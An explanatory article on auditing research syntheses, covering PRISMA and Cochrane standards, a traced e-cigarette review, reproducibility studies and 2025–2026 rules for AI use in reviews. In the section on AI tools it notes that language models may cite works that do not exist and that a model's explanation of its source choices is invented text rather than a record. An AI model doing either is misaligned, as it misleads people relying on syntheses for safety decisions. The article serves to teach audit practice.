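# Auditing AI-generated research syntheses used in safety decisions

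## How a systematic review makes its conclusions checkable

A research synthesis combines the findings of many studies to answer a question. Medicine has long used them, but people also rely on them to judge other risks, as when a regulator decides whether a product may stay on sale, a health ministry weighs a vaccine, or a team estimates how much an AI model would help a novice do something dangerous. Few of these people have time to read the underlying studies. Page, Moher and colleagues (2021) argue in *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* that decision makers need systematic reviews because they would otherwise face more research than they could use.

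The volume of research is only one reason to review it systematically. A single trial is usually too small to detect a rare harm, so evidence about safety often exists only in the combined figures from many trials. A large literature also contains studies that support different answers, so a reader who picks freely can, without being dishonest, end up with the ones that support the answer she expected.

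A systematic review is a synthesis whose authors fix their method in advance and record their searches, selections and judgements. Its conclusion rests on hundreds or thousands of small decisions, such as which databases to search, which abstracts to discard, and which of a trial's several results to use. An audit is a check by someone who did not make the synthesis, working from its records and sources, so it can cover only the decisions that were recorded.

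### Provenance, traceability and reproducibility

Provenance is the record of where each item in a synthesis came from and what the reviewers did to it. For example, the provenance of a table entry of 38 quitters out of 200 people is a note that the figure comes from page 6 of a particular trial report, that the report gave it as 19%, that one reviewer converted the percentage to a count, and that a second reviewer agreed.

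Traceability is the ability to follow a claim back to the passage, study and search that produced it. For example, a reader can start from a sentence in the summary ("patches raise quit rates") and follow it to a pooled figure, the list of trials in the pool, one trial's entry of 38 out of 200, page 6 of that trial's report, and finally the database search that found the report. Good provenance notes don't guarantee traceability, because a spreadsheet of perfectly labelled entries is little help if the summary sentence isn't tied to any figure.

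A review is reproducible if someone else can repeat its recorded steps and get the same, or nearly the same, result. For example, a librarian might run the published search in the same database, with the same date limit, and get 1,180 records where the review reported 1,200. *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible* (Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues, 2023) follows the US National Academies in defining reproducibility as consistent results from the same input data, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Many researchers call this "replicability", as Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*.

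A document can be fully traceable but not reproducible at all. If an author writes an essay with forty citations chosen from memory, and each one is real and supports its sentence, every claim will pass a check. But nobody can find out which studies the author left out, or whether they disagreed with the forty. A reproducible review can still be wrong, because a second team can repeat a bad method faithfully and get the same wrong answer.

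### The steps and the records they leave

Most of the rules for health reviews come from a few documents. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) sets out a 27-item checklist, which replaced a 2009 version that almost 200 journals and review organisations had endorsed. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) adds 16 items about the literature search. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of health interventions, has a Handbook and lists version 6.5 as current (Cochrane, 2024). *Methodological Expectations of Cochrane Intervention Reviews (MECIR)* (Higgins, Lasserson and colleagues, 2023) lists the Handbook's obligations for review authors as numbered standards, C1 to C75.

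Before searching, the reviewers write a protocol that specifies which participants, treatments and study designs count, which outcomes matter, and how they will search, judge bias and combine results. They do this first so that the findings don't influence the method. A team that has already seen the results can exclude an inconvenient trial by tightening an eligibility rule, and the new rule will look reasonable. Cochrane authors may change the plan later, but they must justify the change and may not base it on what the studies found. The protocol is dated and lists any amendments. Under PRISMA, authors give the registration number and say where the protocol can be found, or state that they had none.

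**Search.** The reviewers turn the question into a search string for each database. They join synonyms for the same concept with OR and join different concepts with AND. A typical Cochrane search has one block of terms for the health condition, another for the treatment and another for the type of study. The reviewers aim to find as many eligible studies as they can, even though this also brings in many irrelevant records. Cochrane teams have to search CENTRAL (Cochrane's own register of trials), MEDLINE and, where they have access, Embase, along with trial registers and the reference lists of the studies they include. They also have to rerun the search within the 12 months before publication. They record the string for every database by copying and pasting it exactly as run, and note the platform, any limits, the date and the number of records found. The 2009 version of PRISMA required the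 full search for only one database, but the 2020 version requires it for all of them.

**Removal of duplicates.** Several databases may return the same article, so reviewers remove the extra copies. They also need to recognize different articles about the same study. One trial may produce a protocol, a main paper and a separate paper on harms, and a reviewer who takes these for separate trials counts the same patients more than once. To help prevent this, PRISMA distinguishes between a *record* (a database entry), a *report* (a document) and a *study* (the investigation itself), and Cochrane reviewers group all reports of the same study together. Reviewers state the method or software they used to remove duplicates and the number of copies removed.

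**Screening** means deciding which records belong in the review, first from titles and abstracts and then from full texts. In a Cochrane review, at least two people must independently decide whether to include each study, and they must agree beforehand on how to settle disagreements. A second person is desirable but optional for the first pass through titles and abstracts. Screening produces the counts for a flow diagram, from records found down to studies included, and a list of excluded studies that a reader might reasonably expect to find in the review, with at least one explicit reason for excluding each.

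The list of excluded studies is important to an auditor, even though it appears in an appendix, because she can start there when looking for relevant studies that the review should have included. If a study she has in mind is on the list, she can dispute the reason for excluding it. If it is neither on the list nor among the included studies, either the search missed it or someone rejected it based on its title. She can often tell which by checking the search string.

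During data extraction, reviewers copy the characteristics and results from each report onto a form they have already tested. Cochrane again requires two people to work separately on outcome data, because these numbers directly affect the conclusions. Reviewers must also look for retractions and corrections. The record of this step consists of the form and the numbers extracted from each study. Under PRISMA's last item, reviewers report whether they have made these public.

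**Risk of bias.** For each result, two reviewers independently judge whether the way the study was run could have pushed the answer in one direction, for instance because participants knew which treatment they had. They record the judgement and its grounds, which may be a quotation from the trial report, a summary of the relevant passage, or a note that the judgement rests on something outside the published documents.

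**Pooling.** Where the studies are similar enough, the reviewers combine them in a meta-analysis. For example, if *a* of *n*₁ people in a trial quit smoking in the treatment group and *c* of *n*₂ in the comparison group, the risk ratio is (*a*/*n*₁) ÷ (*c*/*n*₂). In the common inverse-variance method, reviewers work with its logarithm, *y*, whose variance is approximately *v* = 1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*c* − 1/*n*₂. The pooled logarithm is Σ*wy* / Σ*w*, where each trial has the weight *w* = 1/(*v* + τ²), so large trials with many quitters count for more. The term τ² is an estimate of how much the true effect varies between trials. A fixed-effect model sets it to zero. A random-effects model estimates it, which usually widens the interval around the result when the trials disagree. An auditor who has the four counts for each trial and knows which model the reviewers used can redo the calculation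 in minutes, but the pooled ratio alone is not enough. Cochrane therefore requires reviewers to name the effect measure and the model in the protocol.

GRADE is a scheme for rating certainty, meaning how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. Reviewers rate each outcome separately on five considerations: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, imprecision, indirectness (whether the studies match the question in hand) and publication bias (whether studies with unwelcome results are missing). *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025) reprints the GRADE Working Group's four grades under its tables. "High" means great confidence that the true effect is close to the estimate. "Moderate" means the true effect is probably close but could be substantially different, "low" means it may well be substantially different, and "very low"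 means it probably is. Reviewers record the grade and a reason for each step down. Cochrane requires its authors to use the five considerations and document their reasons.

| Step | Record | PRISMA item | Cochrane standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Dated plan, registration number, amendments | 24a–c | C5–C23 |
| Search | String for each database, platform, limits, date, record count | 6, 7; PRISMA-S 1, 8, 9, 13, 15 | C24–C38 |
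| Duplicates | Method or software, number removed | 16a; PRISMA-S 16 | C42 |
| Screening | Counts at each stage, excluded studies with reasons | 8, 16a, 16b | C39–C41 |
| Extraction | Form, characteristics and results by study | 9, 10, 17, 19, 27 | C43–C51 |
| Risk of bias | Judgement and its grounds | 11, 18 | C52–C59 |
| Pooling | Effect measure, model, studies in each pool, variation between them | 12, 13, 20 | C61–C73 |
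| Certainty | Grade for each outcome, reasons for downgrading | 15, 22 | C74–C75 |

The third and fourth columns hold different kinds of rule, which people often confuse. PRISMA and PRISMA-S cover what authors report about a review, while Cochrane's C standards cover how they conduct it. Page and colleagues write in the PRISMA statement that nobody should use it to assess a review's conduct or quality, and that other tools exist for that. Cochrane also separates the two, and in 2023 it replaced its own reporting standards with PRISMA but kept its conduct standards.

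A review can follow PRISMA fully and still be poor. Item 8 requires authors to state how many people screened each record and each full-text report, and whether they worked independently. A review that reports that one person made every screening decision alone satisfies this item but breaches standard C39, which requires two people for the final inclusion decisions. Conversely, a badly reported review may rest on excellent work that no outsider can confirm. An auditor who reads that a review followed PRISMA can therefore expect certain records, but little else. Conduct rules are firmer but allow exceptions. Karla Soares-Weiser, editor in chief of the Cochrane Library, explains that authors may depart from a "mandatory" standard if they can justify it, and from a "highly desirable" one without giving any justification. PRISMA's items on screening, extraction and risk of bias already cover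 automation tools in general terms, and rules written specifically for AI followed in 2025 and 2026.

### Tracing one result: e-cigarettes against nicotine patches and gum

The e-cigarette review by Lindson and colleagues, which Cochrane published on 10 November 2025, is a good example because regulators act on this question. Its main conclusion, stated with high certainty, is that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people quit smoking than nicotine replacement therapy, such as patches and gum. An auditor would call this a decisive claim because advice to smokers would change if it were false.

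The sentence is based on a pooled result, which the abstract reports as a risk ratio of 1.55 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.88) from nine trials with 2,703 participants. The I² value, roughly the percentage of the variation between trials that chance does not explain, is 0%. But the summary-of-findings table reports a risk ratio of 1.51, with an interval from 1.25 to 1.82, for the same outcome, trials and participants.

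The figures 1.51 and 1.55 can't both come from the same calculation. The table puts the quit rate on nicotine replacement at 6 per 100. Multiplying by 1.51 gives 9.06 and multiplying by 1.55 gives 9.3, so either way about nine people in a hundred quit with e-cigarettes, three more than with patches or gum. The ends of the interval also round to the same whole numbers, 8 and 11, so the difference wouldn't change any decision. An audit should still find discrepancies like this, and the trial-level counts and the name of the statistical model would be enough to establish which figure is right.

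Lindson and colleagues explain in a note that they assumed the baseline quit rate of 6 per 100 from outside evidence on people who use nicotine replacement with limited behavioural support, rather than taking it from the comparison groups in the nine trials. Only the ratio comes from the trials, so a regulator whose smokers quit at a different baseline rate should redo the multiplication with that rate.

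The next row of the same table, on serious adverse events, has another small discrepancy. The pool has eight trials, but the comment beside it accounts for only seven, two with no events and five with events that contributed to the effect estimate. In the January 2025 version, also called *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, the corresponding comment accounts for all six trials, two without events and four in the estimate. The most likely explanation is that the comment was only partly updated.

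Comparing the two versions also shows how much the main result changed with new evidence. In January the risk ratio for quitting was 1.59 (1.30 to 1.93), from seven trials and 2,544 people. The November version added two trials with 159 more participants between them, which lowered the ratio slightly and left the certainty rating at high. The interval for ordinary adverse events widened from 0.91–1.17 to 0.73–1.37, even though that analysis also gained two trials. Disagreement between trials could explain this, and so could a switch from a fixed-effect to a random-effects model. Readers can look for the reason in the 2025 protocol updates linked from the November review, which shows why amendments need a public record.

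The review gives reasons for its certainty grades. The evidence on quitting is rated high certainty because the reviewers found no reason to downgrade it. They downgraded the evidence on adverse events one level, to moderate, because the interval includes both benefit and harm. They downgraded the evidence on serious adverse events two levels, to low, because there were fewer than 300 events in total and the interval includes both clinically important benefit and clinically important harm. Someone who cites the review as showing that e-cigarettes are as safe as patches is making a claim that can't be traced to these grades and reasons.

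The nine trials are among 104 completed studies with 30,366 participants in total. Of these studies, 61 are randomised controlled trials and 14 are new to this update. Using the original Cochrane bias tool, Lindson and colleagues judged 11 studies to be at low risk of bias, 70 at high risk (including every non-randomised study) and 23 at unclear risk. Cochrane prefers the tool's successor, RoB 2, but accepts the original "for the time being" (Standard C52). Lindson and colleagues searched CENTRAL, MEDLINE, Embase and PsycINFO up to 1 March 2025, checked reference lists and wrote to study authors. The review was published a little over eight months after the search; Cochrane allows 12 months but prefers six. The earliest step a reader can check is the protocol, first published in 2012 and replaced by an updated one in 2023.

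The flow diagram and the list of exclusions show how a review got from its search results to its included studies. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a smaller review from outside Cochrane, *Real-world evidence on RSV vaccine uptake, effectiveness, and safety in older adults*, which concerns vaccines against a common respiratory virus. The reviewers had 3,900 records after removing duplicates and added 28 by hand from reference lists. They excluded 3,671 on title and abstract, read the remaining 257 in full, excluded 221 of those and kept 36. These numbers account for every record. An appendix names all 221 excluded at the full-text stage, so a reader who misses a particular study can look it up, but the review gives only a total for the 3,671. PRISMA and Cochrane both accept that, so even a model review is traceable only from the full-text stage onwards. To check the earlier decisions,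 an auditor has to run the search again, which works only if the search is reproducible.

### How often human reviews meet the standard

Most systematic reviews don't make their searches checkable. Rethlefsen and colleagues randomly sampled 100 systematic reviews indexed in MEDLINE in November 2021. The reviews reported 453 database searches, with a median of four per review. The team checked each search against six PRISMA-S items and then tried to rerun it, counting it as reproduced if the number of results came within 10% of the original.

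Only 22 of the 453 searches (4.9%) clearly reported all six items. The database and its platform were identifiable for 47.2% of searches, the full search strategy for 29.4%, the exact date for 22.7% and any limits for 22.1%. Of the 100 reviews, 23 printed no search strategy, but 99 included a PRISMA flow diagram. Authors had evidently learned to supply the diagram, which is the most visible record, but often left out the search details needed to check it.

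The team then reran the searches. It had enough information to attempt 291 and could run 274, though 142 required expert guesswork, most often about which platform the original reviewers had used. Forty-seven searches (10.4% of all the reviews' searches) came within 10% of the original number of results, including three that matched it exactly. Six were off by more than 1,000%. Only one of the 100 reviews was reproducible across all its databases.

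The 10.4% figure combines two kinds of failure. Rethlefsen and colleagues could compare result counts for only 88 searches, because for the rest the original count was missing or the rerun had needed expert repair. Of those 88, 47 (just over half) came within 10% of the original count. The larger problem is therefore incomplete reporting of what the reviewers did, and the smaller but still large one is that many well-described searches return different counts when rerun.

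Some of that remaining difference is nobody's fault. *Irreproducibility in searches of scientific literature*, a comparison of search platforms, attributes part of it to changes in the databases' holdings. Publishers add old records, so a search limited to a fixed period can return a different set later. The paper also recommends that reviewers record the institution from which they searched and, preferably, the computer's network address.

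Other samples show higher rates of reproducibility, but on easier tests. In dental medicine, *The effect of librarian involvement on the quality of systematic reviews* found at least one reproducible search in 69.6% of reviews with a librarian among the authors, against 48.8% of those that acknowledged no librarian. Only 23 reviews had a librarian as author, so the gap is uncertain, and teams that recruit a librarian may well be more careful in other ways. In the MEDLINE sample, 22 out of 100 reviews passed a similar test, which required at least one search to be reproducible within 10%.

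Hamilton and colleagues examined whether a poor search record affects a review's conclusions, using ten reviews from November 2020 chosen from 300 partly because their reporting was unusually complete. Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years of experience, reran the searches. Two other researchers went through the full texts, extracted the data and recalculated the first meta-analysis in each review, at first without seeing the original results. The specialists could run 45 of the 46 searches. For the 43 searches with a reported count, one specialist's total differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 cases and the other's in 21. Although both specialists worked from the same published text, their totals differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of the 45 searches.

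For the meta-analyses, Hamilton and colleagues called a result fully replicable if both the pooled estimate and the width of its confidence interval came within 10% of the original. Eight of the ten failed on the blind attempt, and five still failed after the team had sorted out the discrepancies, including its own mistakes. The causes were mostly vague eligibility criteria, missing rules for choosing among several results in one trial, and data-copying errors by the original reviewers. But only one of the ten blind replications differed in a way that might change a reader's mind, by reversing direction or by gaining or losing statistical significance, and none did after the corrections.

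This is only partly reassuring. Ten reviews is a small sample, and the confidence interval for "none" extends to 28%. Two of the unblinded results did change sign or significance when the team varied how it handled unreliable or missing data. The ten reviews were also better reported than most, and the replicators were experts, so a typical review would probably do worse. The replicators started from the full texts that the original reviewers had selected, so they could not recover studies that the first search had missed. The experiment therefore tests whether the later steps are stable, but provides little evidence about omissions.

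The paper also contains an error that shows why traceability is useful. In their introduction, Hamilton and colleagues cite the earlier study as having found that 41 of 88 repeated searches retrieved a *similar* number of records. In that study, 47 were similar and 41 were not. The two numbers are so close that the error does not affect the argument, but it is a small unsupported citation, a real work cited for something it does not say. It appears in a careful paper by specialists in this subject, one of whom was first author of the earlier study. Finding the error takes about two minutes, because anyone can open the cited document and check the numbers.

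An AI-written synthesis can be judged against the written standard, which would let an outsider rebuild a review from its records, or against the average published review, which falls far below that standard. If it lacks a reproducible search, it shares that flaw with many human-written reviews. But readers can ask human reviewers what they did, as Hamilton and colleagues did when they couldn't work out where a discrepancy came from.

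### What three kinds of AI tool leave behind

Hamilton and colleagues say researchers still need to assess the replicability of AI-supported and AI-generated reviews. How fully they can assess it depends on what a tool saves. The same commercial product may work in any of the following ways depending on its settings, so an auditor often has to start by finding out which one produced the document.

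A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, a fragment at a time, according to what is likely to come next. Without a search tool, it writes a synthesis from whatever its training left in its parameters. It runs no search, so there is no search string, set of records, screening or list of exclusions to check. It produces references the same way as the rest of the text, so they may be correct, slightly wrong, or fabricated, meaning that the cited work does not exist. The only record is the prompt and the answer, if somebody saved them, and perhaps the name and version of the model. Running the same prompt again will often produce a different text. Asking the model how it chose its sources doesn't help either, because its answer will be plausible new text rather than a record of what happened.

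A retrieval-augmented tool searches before it writes. It turns the question into one or more queries, matches them against an index of documents, and gives the highest-ranking passages to a language model, which writes an answer from them and adds citations. By default, these citations link sentences to passages, which lets a reader trace the last step of the process. The system also briefly holds the queries, the search date, the contents of the index and the ranked list of passages, but most users never see them. It produces no list of exclusions, so a reader has no way to check what the answer left out. If the tool keeps thirty passages, for example, the thirty-first is dropped because of its rank, without a person or the model judging whether it was eligible.

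A deep research agent plans and runs many searches, opens pages, decides from what it reads where to look next, and then writes a long report with citations. Many of these products also display the queries and the pages visited, which is closer to a search record than anything a plain language model or a simple retrieval tool leaves. But the agent makes up its queries as it goes, so there is no protocol to compare them with. It seldom notes why it passed over a page, and it doesn't count the records found or duplicates removed. Web search results change from day to day, so a second run takes a different path and may finish with different sources. The user gets a second screener, a risk-of-bias form or a GRADE rating only by asking for it, and the agent that made the original choices also does this work unless she sets up a separate check. To draw a flow diagram, she would have to reconstruct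 the run from its activity log, if the product lets her export the log.

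## Rules for using AI in systematic reviews, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025 Cochrane published joint rules on AI with three other organisations that produce reviews: the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy; JBI, a health evidence group at the University of Adelaide; and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) lets review authors use AI provided they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. The statement covers everything from simple rule-based automation to large language models.

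Authors remain accountable for the whole review, including the decision to use an AI tool and any effect its errors have on the findings. They have to justify that decision with evidence that the tool is methodologically sound and suits their review. Suitability is harder to show, because a tool that screens drug trials well may do badly on studies of flood defences. Authors should justify the tool in the protocol, and Flemyng and colleagues provide a template paragraph for doing so. They suggest treating AI use as another trade-off, to be weighed according to who will use the review and how much error those people can tolerate. AI may also reduce errors in rapid reviews, where one person often screens the abstracts alone, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. An AI tool could act as the second screener.

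Authors must disclose AI use whenever the tool makes or suggests a judgement, for instance about a study's eligibility, its risk of bias, the numbers to extract or the certainty of the evidence. They generally don't have to disclose help with spelling and grammar. The examples don't include search strings, which is an odd omission because a model that proposes search terms influences which studies the reviewers see.

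The disclosure gives the tool's name, version, date of use, purpose and limitations, the evidence that it works, and any financial interest the authors have in it. Authors should also publish prompts, outputs, datasets and code "wherever possible and practical". That wording gives them wide discretion to withhold the records an auditor needs most.

### RAISE and the validation of tools

The joint rules are based on a larger set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis). Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, report that the group behind it ran a survey with 164 responses and posted a first version in September 2024. The second version, from summer 2025, has three papers, which cover recommendations for each role, how to build and evaluate tools, and how to choose and use them. The group has since updated it twice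 and submitted it to a journal. A 2026 edition is now available, but Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues (2026), in *GUEST*, checked successive versions and found that the list of recommendations they had worked from had not changed.

Under RAISE, reviewers have the duties repeated in the joint rules and should also share what they learn. Methodologists, the researchers who test AI tools, should evaluate them impartially and publish their data and methods. Developers should do the same for the tools they build, explain where each tool works best and where it fails, declare their interests, and keep monitoring the tool after release. Organisations that produce reviews should include clear AI standards in their policies, help staff follow them, and track AI use. RAISE also covers publishers. Cochrane, which both produces and publishes reviews, has a section for disclosing AI use in its review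 template.

Reviewers can't carry out their duties unless developers carry out theirs, because a reviewer can't judge a tool whose maker publishes nothing about how it was tested. Cochrane has no authority over software companies, but Flemyng reports in *Right tool, right job* that some developers published the missing information after Cochrane contacted them.

Thomas and Hair distinguish verification from validation. Reviewers verify an output by checking that it is correct, for example by reading an AI-drafted paragraph against its sources. They validate a tool by testing whether it performs well enough on material from their own review. Drafting text and translating a search query between databases need only verification, while screening, data extraction and quality assessment need validation. The division makes sense because a person can check a paragraph in a few minutes but can't check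 thousands of screening decisions without redoing the screening.

Before using a tool, reviewers assess five areas: its purpose, the origin of its training and test data, its measured performance, whether the team has the skills to use it, and its documentation and licence terms. Flemyng lists reasons to stop, such as no published validation in a relevant context, or performance claims that come only from the developer. Test data must be separate from the data used to build the tool. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, illustrate this with two medical students, one who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper and one who scored 68% without it. The same rule applies to prompts for a language model, so a team that refines its prompt on 200 abstracts has to test it on different ones.

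Under RAISE, every tool built on a large language model is currently rated "proceed with mitigations". In practice, reviewers must either have people verify the output or run a small validation study within their own review.

There is no agreed standard for how well a tool must perform. The most concrete thresholds come from CESAR, a Cochrane project that will compare AI tools with the usual human process in roughly 15 review updates. For screening, the main measure is sensitivity, the share of relevant studies the tool finds. The team will drop a screening tool if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For data extraction, the corresponding thresholds are 92% and 97%.

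The second condition is lenient when there are few relevant studies. A tool that finds 36 of 40 has a sensitivity of 90%, but the confidence interval reaches about 96%, so the team keeps testing it. If the tool found 360 of 400, the interval would end at about 93% and the team would drop it. These rules are for ending a test early, and a tool that isn't dropped could still miss one relevant study in ten.

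### PRISMA-trAIce and the dispute over its name

For the format of the report, the joint rules send authors back to PRISMA, which mentions automation tools only in general terms. Holst and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, offered a more detailed checklist called PRISMA-trAIce. They work at an institute for aircraft production technology in Hamburg, and they assembled the checklist from existing guidelines for reporting medical AI research. They describe it as having 14 items, although the printed table has 17. It asks authors to report:

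- the name, version and developer of each tool, how others can get access to it, and the exact task it did at each stage
- the data that went in, the format of what came out, and any automatic processing before a person saw it
- the full prompts, settings such as temperature (which controls how much the output varies), and how the team revised the prompts after trying them
- how many people checked the output, whether they worked independently, what share of it they checked and how they settled disagreements
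- how the team measured the tool's performance, against what reference standard, and the results
- the limitations of the tool and how they may have affected the findings

The checklist also comes with a modified flow diagram that gives records excluded by AI their own fields, separate from those excluded by people or by simple rule-based tools, such as software that removes duplicates. Under a footnote to the standard PRISMA 2020 diagram, reviewers who used automation tools should already report automated and human exclusions separately.

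On 18 August 2026 the journal published a letter from five members of the PRISMA Executive, which oversees PRISMA and approves its extensions. Moher, Page and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA-trAIce*, refuse to endorse the checklist as a PRISMA document because its developers didn't follow the Executive's process, which requires rigorous consensus methods. They add that the paper gives very little information about how Holst and colleagues chose the items, and that the checklist's name could confuse authors about how to use it alongside PRISMA 2020.

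Holst and colleagues had conceded much of this in the original paper, where they call the checklist a proposal and say it hasn't been through a formal consensus process or a user study. They argue that such a process takes years and might produce a guideline for technology that people no longer use, and that undisclosed AI use is the more immediate danger. They plan to revise the checklist every year with comments from the research community.

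The letter's signatories don't dispute any particular item in PRISMA-trAIce, and they agree that PRISMA 2020 needs guidance on AI tools. A review team can therefore still use PRISMA-trAIce as a list of things to record, but shouldn't describe the result as compliance with PRISMA. Moher and colleagues wrote in August that members of the Executive were developing official guidance and that it would "soon" be on the PRISMA website.

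### GUEST and ARISMA

Two more sets of guidelines appeared in the summer of 2026. GUEST, from July, contains 51 recommendations by software engineering researchers, who call them preliminary. Some are for people who write reviews with AI, and others are for people who test the tools. GUEST's main addition is advice on measurement.

Most abstracts in a search are irrelevant, so accuracy is a poor measure of a screening tool. Suppose that 100 of 5,000 abstracts are relevant. A tool that rejects everything is right 98% of the time. A tool that finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly keeps 310 others is right only 93.6% of the time, though it is far more useful. Kitchenham and colleagues ask for all four counts: relevant records kept (TP), irrelevant records kept (FP), irrelevant records rejected (TN) and relevant records rejected (FN). They also ask for the Matthews correlation coefficient:

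MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect tool scores 1 and one no better than chance scores 0. The tool that rejects everything gets 0 by convention, and the useful one gets 0.43. But a third tool, which finds only 60 of the 100 relevant abstracts and wrongly keeps 40 others, scores 0.59. It outscores the useful tool despite missing 40 relevant studies instead of 10, because the formula treats missed studies and wrongly kept ones alike. Kitchenham and colleagues therefore recommend adding a weighted version that penalises missed studies more heavily, since reviewers can discard a wrongly kept study later but may never recover a missed one.

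GUEST also deals with contamination. If a published review was in a model's training data, the model may already have seen which studies the reviewers included. Kitchenham and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 papers that tested language models on study selection. Among those that used published reviews as the benchmark, only one reported choosing reviews that could not have been in the training data. Kitchenham and colleagues recommend testing tools inside new reviews instead, as CESAR does. They are also stricter than RAISE about the later steps, saying that reviewers should use generative AI only to check human work in qualitative synthesis and in judging risk of bias.

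Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, focus more on what happens during a review. Their guidelines, from August, require a protocol appendix that lists the model and version, the prompts, the validation plan, the stopping conditions and the ways the tool might fail. During the review, the team keeps a ledger of errors, such as a known study that the model rejected or an unexplained change in its output. The team must also recalibrate whenever the model, its settings, the prompts or the eligibility criteria change, by again comparing the model's decisions with human ones on a pilot set.

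Under ARISMA, a model's results on that pilot set determine what it may do. At the lowest level, it only ranks records for people to read. At the next level, it recommends exclusions, and a person checks every one until the model reaches a sensitivity the team set in advance. For reviews that will inform guidelines, the model may act as a second screener or prioritize records. Moghaddam and Alipour aren't quite consistent about whether the model may exclude records alone in such reviews. In one passage they allow this if the team has validation evidence from the same field, and in another they reserve exclusion for humans.

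A model may fill in a study's country or design, subject to a quick check, but a person must confirm every figure that enters a pooled result against the source. The accuracy figures behind this rule come partly from GPT-4, an old model, so newer ones may need less correction. The rule adds little work because a review usually screens far more abstracts than it pools numbers. Moghaddam and Alipour refined the ARISMA draft in interviews with 21 researchers and information specialists. The interviews were meant to find omissions, so they are not evidence that a team following ARISMA makes fewer mistakes.

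### What medicines agencies ask

A company that wants England's public health system to pay for a drug submits a dossier of evidence, often including a systematic review, to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). In *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, NICE accepts AI only where it has demonstrable value, and wants companies to use more explainable methods first if those would be adequate. The company must declare its use of AI, explain its choice of method, describe the human input, present validation results and report the risks it found. It remains accountable for everything in the dossier. NICE also expects companies to discuss their plans with it and to show that they have protected the tool against manipulation, such as malicious instructions inserted into a prompt.

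Canada's Drug Agency's *Position Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adopts all of NICE's positions with small changes. NICE asks for demonstrable value, whereas the Canadian agency allows AI only when the risks are adequately mitigated. Neither agency explicitly asks companies to report their prompts or model version, though NICE points them to Cochrane's guidance, which covers both. The European Union followed on 15 July 2026 with short general principles for the dossiers in its joint clinical assessments. According to the consultancy Cytel's *The EU HTA AI Guidance Has Arrived* (2026), the principles also leave companies fully responsible.

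*Setting the Bar Without a Number* (2026), a conference abstract, found no numerical performance thresholds for AI tools from NICE, Canada's Drug Agency or IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments. The three agencies do expect an AI tool to perform no worse than two human reviewers and to have very high sensitivity, even if that makes it less efficient.

### When the model is no longer available

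Suppose a team reviewing a vaccine's side effects uses a commercial language model to screen 5,000 abstracts. The model passes 400 to human reviewers and excludes the other 4,600. If the vendor withdraws the model before the review is published, what the team can still do depends on what it saved.

| Rule | Team saved a full log | Team kept only the 400 records |
|---|---|---|
| Justify AI use in the protocol (joint rules) | Yes, if it did so beforehand | Same |
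| Give model, version and date (joint rules) | Yes | Only from memory or billing records |
| Report full prompts and settings (PRISMA-trAIce) | Yes | No |
| Count AI and human exclusions separately (PRISMA-trAIce) | Yes | Totals only |
| Check the exclusions against human judgement (RAISE) | Yes | Only after rebuilding the set of 5,000 |
| Tell readers how to get access to the tool (PRISMA-trAIce) | No | No |
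| Recalibrate after a change of model (ARISMA) | Only with a replacement model | Same |

Now that the original model has been withdrawn, nobody can run it again, even with a log. An exact repeat was doubtful even before the withdrawal. Kitchenham and colleagues point out that vendors announce new models but can change the safety filters, hidden instructions and file processing around a model daily or even hourly without notice. A version number therefore doesn't fully identify the system that screened the abstracts. A team can avoid much of this problem by using a model whose weights it can download and keep.

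If the team saved the withdrawn model's decisions, people can still check them by screening a random sample of the 4,600 exclusions for relevant studies. A human screener who has retired can't repeat her decisions either, and nobody rejects a review for that reason, because her decisions are on record and someone else can check them.

But the sample has to be large. If the model wrongly excluded ten relevant studies, a random sample of 300 exclusions would miss all ten about half the time. People would have to read about 1,200 exclusions for a 95% chance of catching at least one. In a review of a rare harm, where one missing trial could change the answer, it may be safer to screen all 4,600 again.

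Alternatively, the team can give the same abstracts and prompt to a newer model and have people read every abstract where the two models disagree. This takes less work, but it would miss any study that both models wrongly reject.

The team may need a replacement model anyway, because Cochrane limits the age of a search to 12 months. A slow review has to search again, which can bring in several hundred new abstracts after the original model has become unavailable. Under ARISMA, the team has to calibrate the new model before it screens them, and the report should then make clear which model screened which records.

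### How far published reviews comply

Reviews that disclose AI use mostly report using it for writing. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews with explicit AI disclosure* examined 188 reviews with a dedicated AI statement. Three quarters reported using language models, and in 92% the authors used AI or other automation tools to write the manuscript. Only 42% cited a protocol registered in advance, so most gave readers no registered plan to check for decisions about AI. Because the sample excluded reviews without an AI statement, it can't show how many authors use AI without disclosing it.

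*Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), a cross-sectional study in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, found that research on these tools reported good performance "but rarely with verifiable safeguards". This matters because RAISE tells reviewers to rely on published evaluations when they choose a tool.

Dossiers for medicines agencies can be more thorough. *Can AI-Assisted SLRs Meet HTA Standards?* describes two AI-assisted reviews that a company submitted to NICE after discussing its methods with the institute. Measured against settled human decisions, the screening tool found every relevant record in both reviews and rejected about 85% to 87% of the irrelevant ones. Human reviewers made all the decisions on full texts. These are the company's own figures, but they are the kind of evidence the rules call for.

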